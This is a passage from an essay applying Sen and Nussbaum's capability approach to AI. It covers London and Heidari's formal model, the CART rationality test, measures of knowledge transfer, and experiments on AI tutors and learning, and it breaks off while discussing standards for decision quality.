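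Paternalism is sometimes justified. Suppose a man absorbed in conversation boards the wrong train, and his friend pulls him off it. London and Heidari accept this because the friend knows where the man wants to go, the man doesn't realise his mistake, there is no time to tell him, and a tug on the arm harms him less than the wrong journey would. Stopping the whole train would be disproportionate. Similarly, Edith could ask her assistant, while she is calm, to cut off scam calls and block gift card purchases after a scam call. London and Heidari stress that such restrictions should come from the person herself and stay limited. They do not want designers to build generally paternalistic systems, because a system's estimate of what someone values will often be wrong.

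The sets alone are not enough to identify all five wrongs. A monitoring device removes the same options from Edith whether her son installs it out of worry or the manufacturer installs it to sell her data. Distinguishing paternalism from exploitation requires knowing the other party's motive, and the model has no variable for that.

Another problem is exploitation by consent, in which someone in difficulty knowingly accepts an unfair offer that leaves her better off than refusing. London and Heidari argue that unfair treatment takes a person below the threshold for affiliation, which includes being treated as an equal, and so breaks the threshold condition. But if she could have refused and kept a life above every threshold, her Q* was never empty. The offer may well be wrong, but the formula does not explain why.

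Domination raises the difficulty that Pettit found in the case of the indulgent husband. London and Heidari observe that people who rely on a system for something important become vulnerable to its faults. If Edith can no longer shop without her assistant, its manufacturer could raise the price or change the terms at any time. Both conditions compare what she can do before and after an interaction, so they miss any power that the manufacturer holds but has not used.

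### Heitzig and Potham's objection

London and Heidari anticipate that readers might want to put the model into computer-readable form and automate compliance with it. They state that this is "not currently the intended use" and expect it to raise serious ethical and technical difficulties. They want to give AI developers and ethicists a common vocabulary. Heidari told Carnegie Mellon University that they hoped to turn the framework into educational material for designers.

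This answers part of Heitzig and Potham's objection that the model needs a deep understanding of meaning and a list of capabilities that is hard to compile. A machine would need that understanding if it had to work out r and v itself, but a designer can ask Edith what she cares about and already knows that food matters.

The objection also applies to some extent to the robot that Heitzig and Potham propose. In the 2025 version of their paper, they concede that the robot's model of people's habits, social norms and expectations of one another is "semantically loaded". They hope to derive the set of possible goals from what language models have learned about human goals, and they say that systems built on such models already understand social norms. If so, a system could presumably also learn that going hungry is worse than lacking a blue coat.

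Learning what Edith in particular values is much harder. Heitzig and Potham argue that people's goals change and that nobody can identify them reliably, and London and Heidari concede much of this when they warn about paternalism. The objection therefore applies most strongly to using v in a machine, and less to the thresholds, which do not depend on any individual's goals.

London and Heidari use Nussbaum's list of capabilities, but their formulas would work with any other list. In *Envisioning Communities*, Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021) propose that the communities an AI project affects should decide which capabilities it ought to promote, with researchers treating them as partners throughout. The list would still be hard to compile, especially when members of a community disagree. But Heitzig and Potham also have to decide which goals to count as distinct, and community members are better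 placed than engineers to say which differences matter to them.

### Capabilities as a measure of fairness

Some researchers use the capability approach to criticise AI systems without expressing it in formulas. Lundgard (2020), in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, first distinguishes a measure, the thing people should have a fair share of, from a rule, which is how to share it. A principle of equal predictive accuracy, for example, has accuracy as its measure and equality as its rule. Researchers on fair machine learning often call the whole principle a "fairness metric", which makes it easy to argue about the rule and take the measure for granted.

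Lundgard argues that the field, drawing on Rawls, has often treated unfairness as a problem of allocating resources, and that Sen's criticism of Rawls therefore applies to the field too. Suppose Edith's assistant understands 95 per cent of what she says and 95 per cent of what her neighbour says. When it fails, the neighbour can type his order, but Edith's hands shake too much for her to type. They are equal by the accuracy measure, but only the neighbour can be sure of getting groceries.

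A measure of justice need not be a single number, or even numerical, so a company could assess several capabilities and describe some in words. But Lundgard also asks whether a measure is publicly legible and verifiable, and accuracy has an advantage on this test. Anyone with the test data can recalculate an accuracy score, but the lives that Edith could have led can't be inspected. A company could instead test whether people with different disabilities manage to complete an order. Outsiders could check the results, although the test would measure a functioning rather than a capability.

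### Auditing the assumptions behind a tool

Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, offer a more practical method. They note that London and Heidari use the capability approach to formalise ethical concerns. Ratti and Graves instead want to guide the daily decisions of people who build AI tools. They ask which conversion factors a person needs to benefit from a tool, and how its developers have dealt with those factors in the data and the design.

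Their main example is an American algorithm that predicted which patients were at greatest risk. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 that it rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients. The developers had used health care spending as a proxy for medical need, assuming that everyone who was ill could get treatment. Spending is a reasonable guide to need among people who can get care, but someone without insurance or a nearby clinic may be very ill even though almost nothing is spent on their care.

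Ratti and Graves also imagine a company that delivers meals to people with diabetes and uses an AI tool to choose the recipients from medical records. Frozen meals are no use to someone without a freezer or a microwave. Developers might leave out scanned documents because they contain more errors, which would exclude patients from poorer districts whose records exist only as scans. A missing test result could mean that a patient had no transport to the clinic, or that she was carefully monitoring her own blood sugar at home.

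They propose an audit inside the company, in four steps:

1. The developers document how they built the tool.
2. Software searches the documents for passages that bear on conversion factors, using terms that the auditors choose.
3. Auditors trained in ethics or social science analyse those passages.
4. The auditors and developers meet to discuss how to change the design.

Ratti and Graves do not combine the answers into a score, but they suggest that setting a minimum, such as one nutritious meal a day for everyone, could make the remaining optimisation problem easier. London and Heidari use thresholds in a similar way. Such a minimum leaves developers less to trade off.

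The audit is voluntary, and the company can ignore its results. Ratti and Graves examine only health, to keep the example simple, so they would not notice if delivered meals led people to stop eating with their friends. They also have not reported trying the procedure on a real product. The audit's weakest step is probably the search, which can find only what the developers wrote down. If nobody thought about freezers, the documents will not mention them, and the auditors are more likely to hear of the problem from a patient without a freezer.

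## Reasoning as a capability

Suppose that a company wants to know whether its AI assistant makes people better at reasoning. It could measure three different things:

- *Aided performance* is how well people do with the tool.
- *Unaided performance* is how well they do when someone takes the tool away.
- *Potential performance* is how well they could do without the tool if they chose to try.

A puzzle shows why these differ. A notebook and a pen cost £2.20 together, and the notebook costs £2 more than the pen. The pen costs 10p, although it seems to cost 20p. If it did cost 20p, the notebook would cost £2.20 by itself. Psychologists use puzzles like this, in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong, in the Cognitive Reflection Test. The table gives invented scores out of 20 for three people who take such a test.

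| | With an assistant | Alone | Alone, trying hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farid | 19 | 8 | 17 |
| Grace | 19 | 8 | 9 |
| Hana | 19 | 16 | 17 |

Farid and Grace have the same aided and unaided scores, but Farid knows how to check an answer and seldom does, while Grace doesn't know how. They differ as a man who fasts differs from a man who has no food. Burgoyne (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, describes rationality as both a disposition to think analytically and an ability to do it, and Farid has only the ability.

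The last column is the closest of the three to what Sen means by a capability, and it is the hardest to fill in. An examiner can pay people for right answers or warn them that the puzzles are tricky, but if Grace still does badly, he can't be sure that she tried.

The first column may contain very little information about the person. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) cites results from 2023 in which people answered 38 per cent of such puzzles correctly and ChatGPT-4 answered 96 per cent. Someone who copied every answer from the chatbot would also get 96 per cent, and her score would measure the model's performance.

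### Reading glasses, libraries and rented tools

In the capability approach, a tool is a resource, and what matters is what a person can do with it. The approach therefore doesn't support judging people only by their unaided performance. Someone who needs glasses to read a contract is able to read it, and testing her without them would measure her eyesight instead of her ability to read. A library likewise expands what a student can find out, even if he couldn't recite the books from memory.

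People also give up skills without losing anything important. In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) points out that most people no longer navigate by the stars or calculate with logarithm tables. A doctor does not need to calculate every risk score by hand, but she does need to notice when a number is clinically implausible.

Dependence on a tool still matters, partly because someone may withdraw the tool. A woman owns her glasses, but Edith might depend on a company's AI assistant for her shopping. She would then have the capability without capability security, because she couldn't count on keeping it. The risk is small for a tool she could easily replace and larger for one that a single company controls.

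A person who wears glasses also still does the reading herself, whereas an assistant can give its user a conclusion without her following any of the steps. Following them may not matter if she only needs the answer, but it does if she has to defend the answer to a patient or a court, or if the assistant sometimes makes mistakes that she would have to catch.

A measure of human capability needs two scores, one for what people know and can do, and one for what they achieve together with AI. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca et al., 2026), a review of research on AI and human skills, makes this distinction. With only a combined score, a company could not tell whether output had gone up while its staff became less able to supervise the AI system.

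### Reasoning about what to aim for

Tests of reasoning usually take a person's aims as given. Practical reason, as Nussbaum defines it, includes forming those aims and reflecting critically on them. Suppose Grace's father has decided that she will become an accountant. A test could show whether she can compare the cost of two courses and estimate her chances of passing the exams, without showing whether she has asked herself if she wants to be an accountant or whether she could refuse.

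Yao argues that people would still need this kind of reasoning even if AI could perfectly carry out any task once they had specified the goal. They would have to choose the goal and notice when a target had replaced the purpose it was meant to serve. They would also need to give reasons for relying on the result, contest it, refuse or redesign the arrangement, and take part in the practices through which they learn to judge such things. Yao does not offer these five capacities as a validated scale.

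It is hard to see how anyone could mark a test of choosing one's aims. The question about the pen has the same answer, 10p, for everyone, but there is no answer key for whether Grace should become an accountant. An examiner who marked her plan of life would be judging how she should live, which Nussbaum wants governments to avoid. He could instead ask whether Grace has considered other plans, can explain her choice and could change her mind later. Her answers would be evidence about her practical reason, but they would also depend on how freely she could talk in front of her father.

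### The Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking

In their 2016 book *The Rationality Quotient*, the psychologists Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak published the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART), which tests how well people's beliefs fit the evidence and how well their choices serve their goals. The test deliberately leaves aside whether those goals are sensible, according to Scattered Thoughts' *notes on the rationality quotient* (2017), a reader's summary of the book.

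The full version takes up to three hours and has 20 subtests.

| Group | Subtests | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Probability and science | 2 | Using base rates and sample sizes; looking for evidence that could prove a hypothesis wrong |
| Resisting easy answers | 4 | Puzzles with tempting wrong answers; invalid arguments with believable conclusions; choosing the better odds; working through every possibility |
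| Consistency and fairness | 6 | Ignoring irrelevant wording and numbers; judging arguments apart from one's own opinions; knowing how much one knows; waiting for a larger reward |
| Useful knowledge | 4 | Numeracy, personal finance, expected value and common risks |
| Misleading beliefs | 4 | Superstition, hostility to science, conspiracy theories and self-defeating beliefs |

Sixteen of the subtests measure performance. The four on misleading beliefs are questionnaires, which people can fake more easily. Another four questionnaires, on attitudes such as open-mindedness, don't count towards the total.

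As *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* explains, the CART assigns points to each subtest and calculates an overall score from them. The points work as weights, with scientific reasoning worth up to 20 and the puzzles with tempting answers worth up to 10. Someone who falls for every tempting answer can therefore make up the loss with half the points for scientific reasoning. The Human Development Index allows similar trade-offs between health and income.

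Such a person may be unusual, because people who do well on some subtests tend to do well on others. Scattered Thoughts reports that the two subtests on probability and science alone correlate at 0.88 with the full score. Even with a high correlation across hundreds of people, some individuals can still have very uneven results. In Visser's *Interview with Keith Stanovich* (2016), Stanovich advises readers to interpret the total "with caution". The single pattern that best summarises the 20 scores accounts for only 31 per cent of the variation among people, and the best four patterns for 49 per cent.

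Stanovich defends the test by comparing rationality to driving. Braking, cornering and knowing the rules of the road all help to prevent accidents, so they all count as driving skill, whether or not the same people are good at all of them. The comparison supports testing many kinds of thinking, but it does not support adding up the results, because excellent cornering does not make up for not knowing the rules.

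The total also overlaps heavily with intelligence. Ritchie (2017), reviewing the book, points out that the total correlates at about 0.7 with a short set of verbal tests, which therefore account for nearly half its variation. But the overlap is uneven. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* reports that myside bias, the habit of judging evidence by whether it suits one's own side, is almost unrelated to intelligence among university students. An employer who hired the person with the highest total might get someone very intelligent who can't judge a rival's argument fairly.

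Even a single subtest score may combine several things. Tillema, Bouwmeester and colleagues (2021), in *Psychometric properties of the short-form CART*, gave a Dutch translation of the shorter version to 185 first-year engineering students and checked whether the questions in each of its 12 parts, including one attitude questionnaire, formed a single scale. In two parts all the questions did, and in three only some did. In the other seven, no group of questions formed a scale. The students found the test tedious and skipped a fifth of the questions on average, so the result may partly reflect boredom.

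The researchers also had to replace 11 of the 24 questions on conspiracy theories because they were specific to North America. In another review of the book, Makay (2019) similarly complains that the questions on finance and risk depend on where people live.

It is also unclear whether the CART measures unaided or potential performance. Its designers want to know whether people make an effort without a cue, as they would have to in everyday life. Scattered Thoughts objects that anyone with the relevant education can see what most of the questions are testing. Farid might recognise a trick question in the exam and answer it correctly, then fall for the same trick when he buys a phone contract.

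### What researchers have measured in people who use AI

Much of the evidence on AI and critical thinking is self-reported. Riva and colleagues describe a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in generative AI reported thinking less critically when they used it, and those with more confidence in themselves reported thinking more critically. These reports do not measure how well anyone reasoned, since a person who misses an error may sincerely report having checked the work carefully.

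In a survey of 666 people, also in the review, those who used AI more often had lower critical-thinking scores. A statistical analysis linked the difference to cognitive offloading, or handing mental work to a tool. But each person answered the survey only once, so the results can't show which came first. People who dislike hard thinking may use AI more. *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that comparatively few studies combine people's everyday AI habits with an objective measure of unaided reasoning.

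*ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers* (2025) randomly assigned people to write a response to a reasoning task with ChatGPT or without help. Random assignment deals with the problem of cause and effect, but the study still relied on self-reports. The ChatGPT group reported less mental engagement afterwards, as one would expect from any tool that saves effort, including a calculator. The questionnaire did not test whether participants could still do the task alone.

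Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured performance directly in three experiments with 1,372 people, using an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test and an AI that was sometimes wrong. According to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, people accepted the AI's wrong answers 80 per cent of the time. Time pressure and incentives affected how well people did, but faulty advice lowered their accuracy under all these conditions. People who trusted AI more, or who enjoyed thinking less, were more likely to follow its advice.

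Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which makes it sound worse than it need be. If people get 38 per cent of the puzzles right alone and an assistant gets 96 per cent right, someone who only wants to be correct does well to accept every answer. But she can't pick out the 4 per cent that are wrong. The experiments measured how well people performed while using an unreliable tool, so they do not show that using it made anyone worse at reasoning.

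Riva and colleagues report experiments in which 1,222 people worked on short arithmetic and reading tasks. Some had an AI assistant for about ten minutes and then lost it. Afterwards they solved fewer problems and gave up more often than people who had never had it, especially if they had asked for answers instead of hints. People don't forget arithmetic in ten minutes, so the drop may well come from lower motivation or from the sudden change, as the review acknowledges. In terms of the table, the assistant probably made people more like Farid than like Grace.

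A smaller study gives more reason to worry about potential performance. Fifty-two software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library, with AI assistance assigned at random. On a later quiz, those who had used AI scored about 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. Trying harder on the quiz would not have helped with material they had never learned. But a quiz on one library does not test reasoning in general, and in some classroom experiments students who had used AI did better on later tests without it. Most of the evidence in the review covers minutes to weeks, so it can't show what years of use would do.

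Some researchers now define critical thinking in a way that presupposes AI. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) treats it as actively assessing the quality and reliability of the system's output. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025), which develops a scale for it, argues that older tests overlook problems such as fluent but inaccurate answers. Measuring this is useful, but someone who checks often may still check poorly, and a person may check little because she has learned that a tool is reliable for the job at hand.

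### A profile of what a decision-maker understands

Reasoning can be assessed without adding up the results. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, illustrate the advantage with a high jumper. A coach who knows that she can clear two metres can predict her next jump better than one who knows only that she has cleared 85 per cent of her attempts. The paper applies the idea mainly to AI systems but suggests extending it to human workers.

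*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a profile for people who decide whether to deploy an advanced AI system. Such decisions often rely on a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. In the past, writing a good safety case showed that its writers understood the system. Now that AI can help to write it, a safety case may look coherent even though nobody has understood it. Bloomfield had already suggested in *Understanding* (2026) that decision-makers should state what they understand and why that is enough. The profile breaks this down into five abilities.

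| Ability | What the decision-maker should be able to do |
|---|---|
| Reason | Trace how the main claims follow from the evidence |
| Explain | Retell the argument in her own words, including to a critic |
| Predict | Say what would happen to the argument if some evidence were weaker or the system had a different use |
| Challenge | Find plausible objections and simplifications that hide too much |
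| Revise | Say how the argument would have to change to support the decision |

She needs each ability for four subjects: the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and the reasons for considering this decision instead of another. This gives a grid of 20 entries, which Barrett and colleagues do not add up.

One of their examples is an imaginary robot maker that wants an AI agent to write code for its products. Suppose the manager responsible can't follow the statistics in one safety test. She may rely on the specialists who ran it, as long as she records that she is doing so, gives good reasons for trusting them, and understands what the test contributes to the argument. For anything else she doesn't understand, she has to state whether her decision depends on it. If it does, she must learn more, find someone she has reason to trust, or not decide.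 The proposal therefore lets her use experts and libraries while showing where she depends on them.

In some of the tests, the manager has no automated help. She might have to defend the safety case, or find the flaw in a plausible argument that an AI has produced. A fluent statement that an assistant wrote for her would not be enough to pass either test.

The manager's understanding can fail on the fourth subject alone, however well she does on the other three, if she has compared two coding agents without asking whether the company should use one at all. This subject comes closer to practical reason than anything in the CART, because she has to explain why she is asking the right question. But the profile is about a single decision in her job, and she could do well on it without ever having chosen the job.

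Barrett and colleagues worked out what the tests could look like, but have not yet tried them on decision-makers. They also give no general rule for how well the manager must do in each entry, and she herself makes the main claim, that her understanding is sufficient. People may be especially bad at admitting gaps after consulting an AI. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that this happens even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. Someone other than the manager should probably run the tests, preferably someone who would not mind finding that she isn't ready to decide.

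## Knowledge transfer as a capability

The phrase "knowledge transfer" has two meanings. Psychologists use it for *application*, in which a learner uses what she knows in a new situation, as when she works out the cost of a loan with percentages she learned at school. Managers usually mean *transmission*, in which one person or system passes knowledge to another. For example, a retiring engineer might explain a machine to his successor, or a chatbot might explain a tax rule to a user.

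In Sen's terms, an explanation is a resource. How much a person can do with it depends on conversion factors, such as what she already knows and how much time she has to practise. A measure of transmission can therefore rise while a measure of application falls. Suppose Grace is starting an accountancy course and could have either of two tutors. One shows her 20 worked solutions, while the other shows her 8 and leaves her to struggle with the remaining exercises. The table gives invented results from a week later.

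| | Worked solutions she can reproduce | New problems she can solve, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor who shows 20 | 18 | 3 |
| Tutor who shows 8 | 7 | 6 |

A college that switched to the first tutor would more than double the knowledge transmitted and halve what Grace can do with it.

### Nine ways to vary a test of transfer

Near transfer is applying knowledge in a situation very similar to the one in which it was learned, and far transfer is applying it in a very different one. Psychologists have argued for a century about whether far transfer happens. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, attributed the lack of resolution to researchers comparing "apples and oranges". They proposed nine dimensions for describing a test of transfer, three for the content of what someone learned and six for the context in which she has to use it. The examples below assume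 that Grace has learned about compound interest from a worksheet.

| Dimension | What could vary |
|---|---|
| *Content* | |
| Learned skill | She repeats a fixed procedure, or applies a general principle |
| Performance change | She gets faster, makes fewer mistakes, or tackles the problem differently |
| Memory demands | Someone tells her which method to use, or she has to think of it |
| *Context* | |
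| Knowledge domain | The problem is about savings, or about bacteria that multiply |
| Physical context | She is in the classroom, or at a bank |
| Temporal context | It is the next day, or ten years later |
| Functional context | She is taking an exam, or borrowing money |
| Social context | She works alone, or with a salesman waiting for her answer |
| Modality | She writes the answer down, or has to say it aloud |

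Grace might solve another savings problem the next day, solve the one about bacteria only after a hint, and sign a bad loan ten years later. Any claim about how much of her knowledge transferred has to specify the situation. Even if each of the six contexts had only two settings, there would be 64 kinds of situation, and her average score would depend on which of them the examiner chose. Barnett and Ceci call it "misguided" to estimate a single effect size for far transfer. They find substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions, but researchers have not tested many of the conditions that matter most.

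The taxonomy doesn't identify which situations matter. If Grace wants to manage her own money, the bank matters more than the bacteria, and for a biologist it would be the other way round. Scoring transfer therefore takes the same kind of judgement as choosing a list of capabilities.

### What a usable measure needs

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) separates performance, which is what people visibly do while they are acquiring a skill, from learning, which is a lasting change that survives a delay and a change of conditions. Either can improve without the other. A measure of what an AI tool teaches therefore needs four things:

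- *A test before.* Without one, the tool gets credit for what people already knew.
- *A delayed test without the tool.* A test on the same day may pick up things people will forget by the weekend.
- *New problems.* Repeating the practice problems would reward people for remembering the answers.
- *A comparison group*, preferably chosen at random. People often improve with practice whether or not they have the tool.

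If A is the average score of people with the tool and B that of people without it, the effect of the tool is

(A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

Suppose both groups start at 40. If the group with the tool reaches 55 and the other reaches 52, the tool has added 3 points, although its users improved by 15. If the other group instead reaches 60, the tool has left its users 5 points below where they would have been without it, though they may still feel that it helped.

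A company cannot work this out from records of how people use its product. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* points out that those records come mostly from skilled people getting work done and don't show who is learning what. Controlled studies do measure learning, but mostly among students and novices, and not over years of ordinary use.

### An experiment in a Turkish high school

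Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two AI tutors on nearly a thousand pupils in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design in detail. About fifty classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions in the autumn of 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised on set problems, and then they took a closed-book exam. Every exam problem closely resembled one they had practised, and both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

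The researchers gave each class one of three kinds of help during practice:

- *Books.* Pupils had their notes and textbook.
- *GPT Base.* Pupils also had a chat window like ChatGPT's, running OpenAI's model GPT-4.
- *GPT Tutor.* Pupils had the same model with instructions to give hints and withhold the answer. Teachers also supplied it with the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes.

GPT Base raised practice grades by 48 per cent and GPT Tutor by 127 per cent. On the exam, pupils who had used GPT Base did 17 per cent worse than pupils who had used books and never had AI. Pupils who had used GPT Tutor did about as well as the pupils with books. The table shows the scores out of 100, using the averages and estimated effects in the earlier version.

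| | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch" and did too little of the thinking themselves. The pupils' most common message asked for the answer. GPT Base may also have taught them wrong methods, since it answered the practice problems correctly only about half the time, but pupils who had used it did not do clearly worse on exam problems where its reasoning about the matching practice problem was often faulty. The hints are therefore the more likely reason GPT Tutor did no harm, although the experiment can't prove this, because GPT Tutor had both the hints and the correct solutions.

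Pupils who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the problem. Even high-achieving pupils were too optimistic, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*.

Practice scores alone would also have suggested that the chatbots made pupils' capabilities more equal. Both chatbots narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger pupils during practice, but the gap returned in the exam.

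The experiment has two of the four features of a good measure: a comparison group and new problems, though these were only slightly new. It used the previous year's grades instead of a test beforehand. Its main weakness is that pupils took the exam minutes after practising, so it does not show whether the difference would have lasted.

### How practice scores pick the wrong tutor

Anyone choosing a tutor by practice scores in the Turkish school would have chosen GPT Tutor, which at least did no harm. But a company that trains a tutor to raise practice scores can easily end up with one that teaches nothing.

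Suppose a pupil works through 20 problems, each of a different kind. When she tries a problem herself, she has an even chance of getting it right. The tutor gives away the answers to a share q of the problems, and she copies those down correctly. Her expected practice score is

20q + 10(1 − q) = 10 + 10q

Suppose also that she learns only from the problems she tries herself, and that a quarter of those lessons last a week. The number of kinds of problem she has learned to solve is then

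¼ × 20(1 − q) = 5(1 − q)

| Share of answers given away | Practice score out of 20 | Kinds of problem learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| ½ | 15 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 |

A system that makes small changes to the tutor and keeps those that raise the practice score will increase q until it reaches 1, where the score is highest and the pupil learns nothing. In real classrooms, beginners often benefit from seeing a few worked solutions, so the best q is probably above zero. Maximizing the practice score won't find this value, because the score rises with every answer the tutor gives away. The company would have to choose q by testing pupils a week later without the tutor.

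### Three correct answers in a row

A school might try to avoid this by making pupils show that they understand something before they move on. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues tested such a rule in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026), with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee. All used the same mathematics program, with videos, exercises and worked solutions. The program randomly gave half of them an AI tutor, which responded to mistakes with questions and step-by-step guidance. Separately, it required half of the pupils to get three answers in a row right before going on.

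Each pupil practised one of two topics. About a week later, everyone took a test on both, and each pupil's score on the topic she had not practised was used to estimate roughly how well she would have done without practice. The test questions were new to the pupils but of the same type as the exercises.

Among pupils without AI, the rule raised the share who got three questions in a row right on the first exercise by 28.7 percentage points. They also answered between four and five more questions and spent almost seven more minutes on the exercise. Yet the rule alone had no detectable effect on their scores a week later. Oreopoulos and colleagues can't tell exactly why, but they mention lucky guesses and familiarity with similar questions. A pupil with an even chance of getting each question right would get three in a row after 14 questions on average, without having learned anything.

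The AI tutor did better when combined with the rule. Pupils with both scored about three percentage points higher on the first exercise's test question than pupils with the rule alone, but no higher on the matching question from the topic they had not practised. This gain is only marginally significant, so it may be due to chance. If real, it is about as large as the benefit of practising at all.

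The AI tutor seems to have helped most after mistakes. Pupils who used it were more likely to get their next attempt right, though they took longer over it and completed fewer questions in the lesson. A company that rewarded its program for the number of questions completed would have removed the only feature that showed signs of producing lasting learning.

### Other evidence of gains and losses

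*Does the Use of Generative AI Undermine Learning* reports two randomised experiments that tested people 14 days later. Using a language model did not impede learning when people wrote an essay, but it reduced learning by 1.3 standard deviations, a very large effect, when they produced references. The suggested explanation is that references follow strict rules, which makes the work more burdensome and handing it over more tempting. That is plausible, but the two tasks also differ in other ways.

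Oreopoulos and colleagues also review more encouraging studies, including some that found benefits from AI tutoring in college physics and in mathematics in Ghana. In another randomised trial, a system called Tutor CoPilot gave live suggestions to human tutors, whose pupils became more likely to master their topics. The gains were especially large for pupils whose tutors had lower initial ratings. Tutors with the system asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers. Transmission and application improved together here, perhaps because knowledge passed from the AI to the tutor and the pupil had no chatbot to ask for the answer.

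*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment in which software developers with AI learned less about a new programming library than those without it. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how. The group with AI was not significantly faster either, because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to the assistant.

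Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the developers' screens and sorted those who had AI by how they used it.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
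| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The best and worst results came from people using the same assistant, so what people learn from a tool depends heavily on how they use it. But the groups were tiny, and the developers chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or more experienced, so telling the others to do the same might not raise their scores as much. The quiz also came right after the task, so it did not measure how much either group would remember a month later.

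### Choosing not to learn

The developers were told to finish as fast as they could and received a flat fee of $150. A developer who pasted in the assistant's code was doing what the researchers had asked. Her low score shows that she didn't learn the library, but she may have been able to.

The capability approach values the opportunity to learn but leaves adults to decide which opportunities to take, so a measure that treated every unlearned skill as a loss would conflict with it. If Edith asks her assistant to write a letter to the gas company, she wants the letter, and an assistant that gave her hints on drafting it would be treating her like a pupil. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should be free to choose between an AI system that simply follows instructions and one that fosters their long-term development. It objects to others setting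 development goals for users.

Children are different, since Nussbaum would have governments require them to attend school whether or not they want to. So the Turkish exam results are a fair criticism of GPT Base as a tool for pupils. The same results among adults who only wanted answers would not show that anything had gone wrong.

An adult's choice not to learn deserves less deference if she misjudges what she loses by it. The Turkish pupils thought they were learning as much as usual, and an adult could easily make the same mistake. Someone who hands her work to an AI assistant, believing that she is still learning the skill, hasn't chosen to go without it. A company could correct this mistake cheaply by offering its users an occasional test without the assistant.

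The choice also has to remain open. A developer who ignores the library this month can learn it next month if her employer still gives her work that requires it. Yao warns that each successful delegation can remove an occasion for practice, and that an institution may then reorganise on the assumption that nobody needs the skill. The developer has then lost the capability, even if nobody forbade her to learn.

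Yao also distinguishes whether a task or technique is obsolete from whether people still need what they learned by doing it. Software can add up an accountant's columns, but she may have learned to spot an implausible total by adding them by hand. Nobody can learn everything, so Yao asks only that enough people, including some of those the work affects, keep the ability to question it. One developer who never learns to find errors does little harm, but if every developer at a firm makes the same choice, nobody there can check the code.

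To build a measure that respects people's aims, researchers could first ask them what they want to be able to do for themselves. Grace might want to understand loans but not company accounts, whatever her father thinks. The researchers could then give a random half of the participants a version of the assistant designed to teach what they asked to learn, and later test everyone without the assistant. But such a measure would still face the problem of adaptive preferences, because a woman whose teachers always told her she was bad at mathematics may not think of asking to learn it.

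## Decision quality as a capability

Reasoning and knowledge matter partly because they help people decide what to do. A company could assess whether its AI system improves people's decisions by looking at their outcomes, but outcomes depend on luck as well as judgement.

### A good bet that loses

Suppose a friend offers Hana a bet on one roll of a fair die. She wins £5 if it lands on any number from 1 to 5 and loses £10 if it lands on 6. Her average gain is

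5/6 × £5 − 1/6 × £10 = £2.50

Hana can afford to lose £10 and doesn't mind gambling, so she accepts. The die lands on 6 and she loses the £10, but she was right to accept given what she knew. If Farid refuses the same bet because he has misjudged the odds, he ends up £10 better off than Hana despite making a worse decision.

Results are more informative when someone makes the same kind of decision many times. If Hana took the bet 20 times, she would lose money overall only if she rolled at least seven sixes, which has a probability of about 4 per cent. But most people choose a career or a home only a few times, so their luck may never even out.

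### Four standards for a decision

Anyone who wants to judge a decision without waiting for its outcome needs another standard. There are four main candidates:

- *Expected utility.* For each option, multiply the value to the person of every possible outcome by its probability, and add up the results. A good decision picks the option with the highest total.
- *Calibration.* Of all the things a person calls 70 per cent likely, about 70 per cent should happen.
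- *Consistency.* Her judgements should not contradict each other or change with irrelevant wording.
- *Considered values.* Her choice should fit what she cares about on reflection, which London and Heidari distinguish from her passing preferences.

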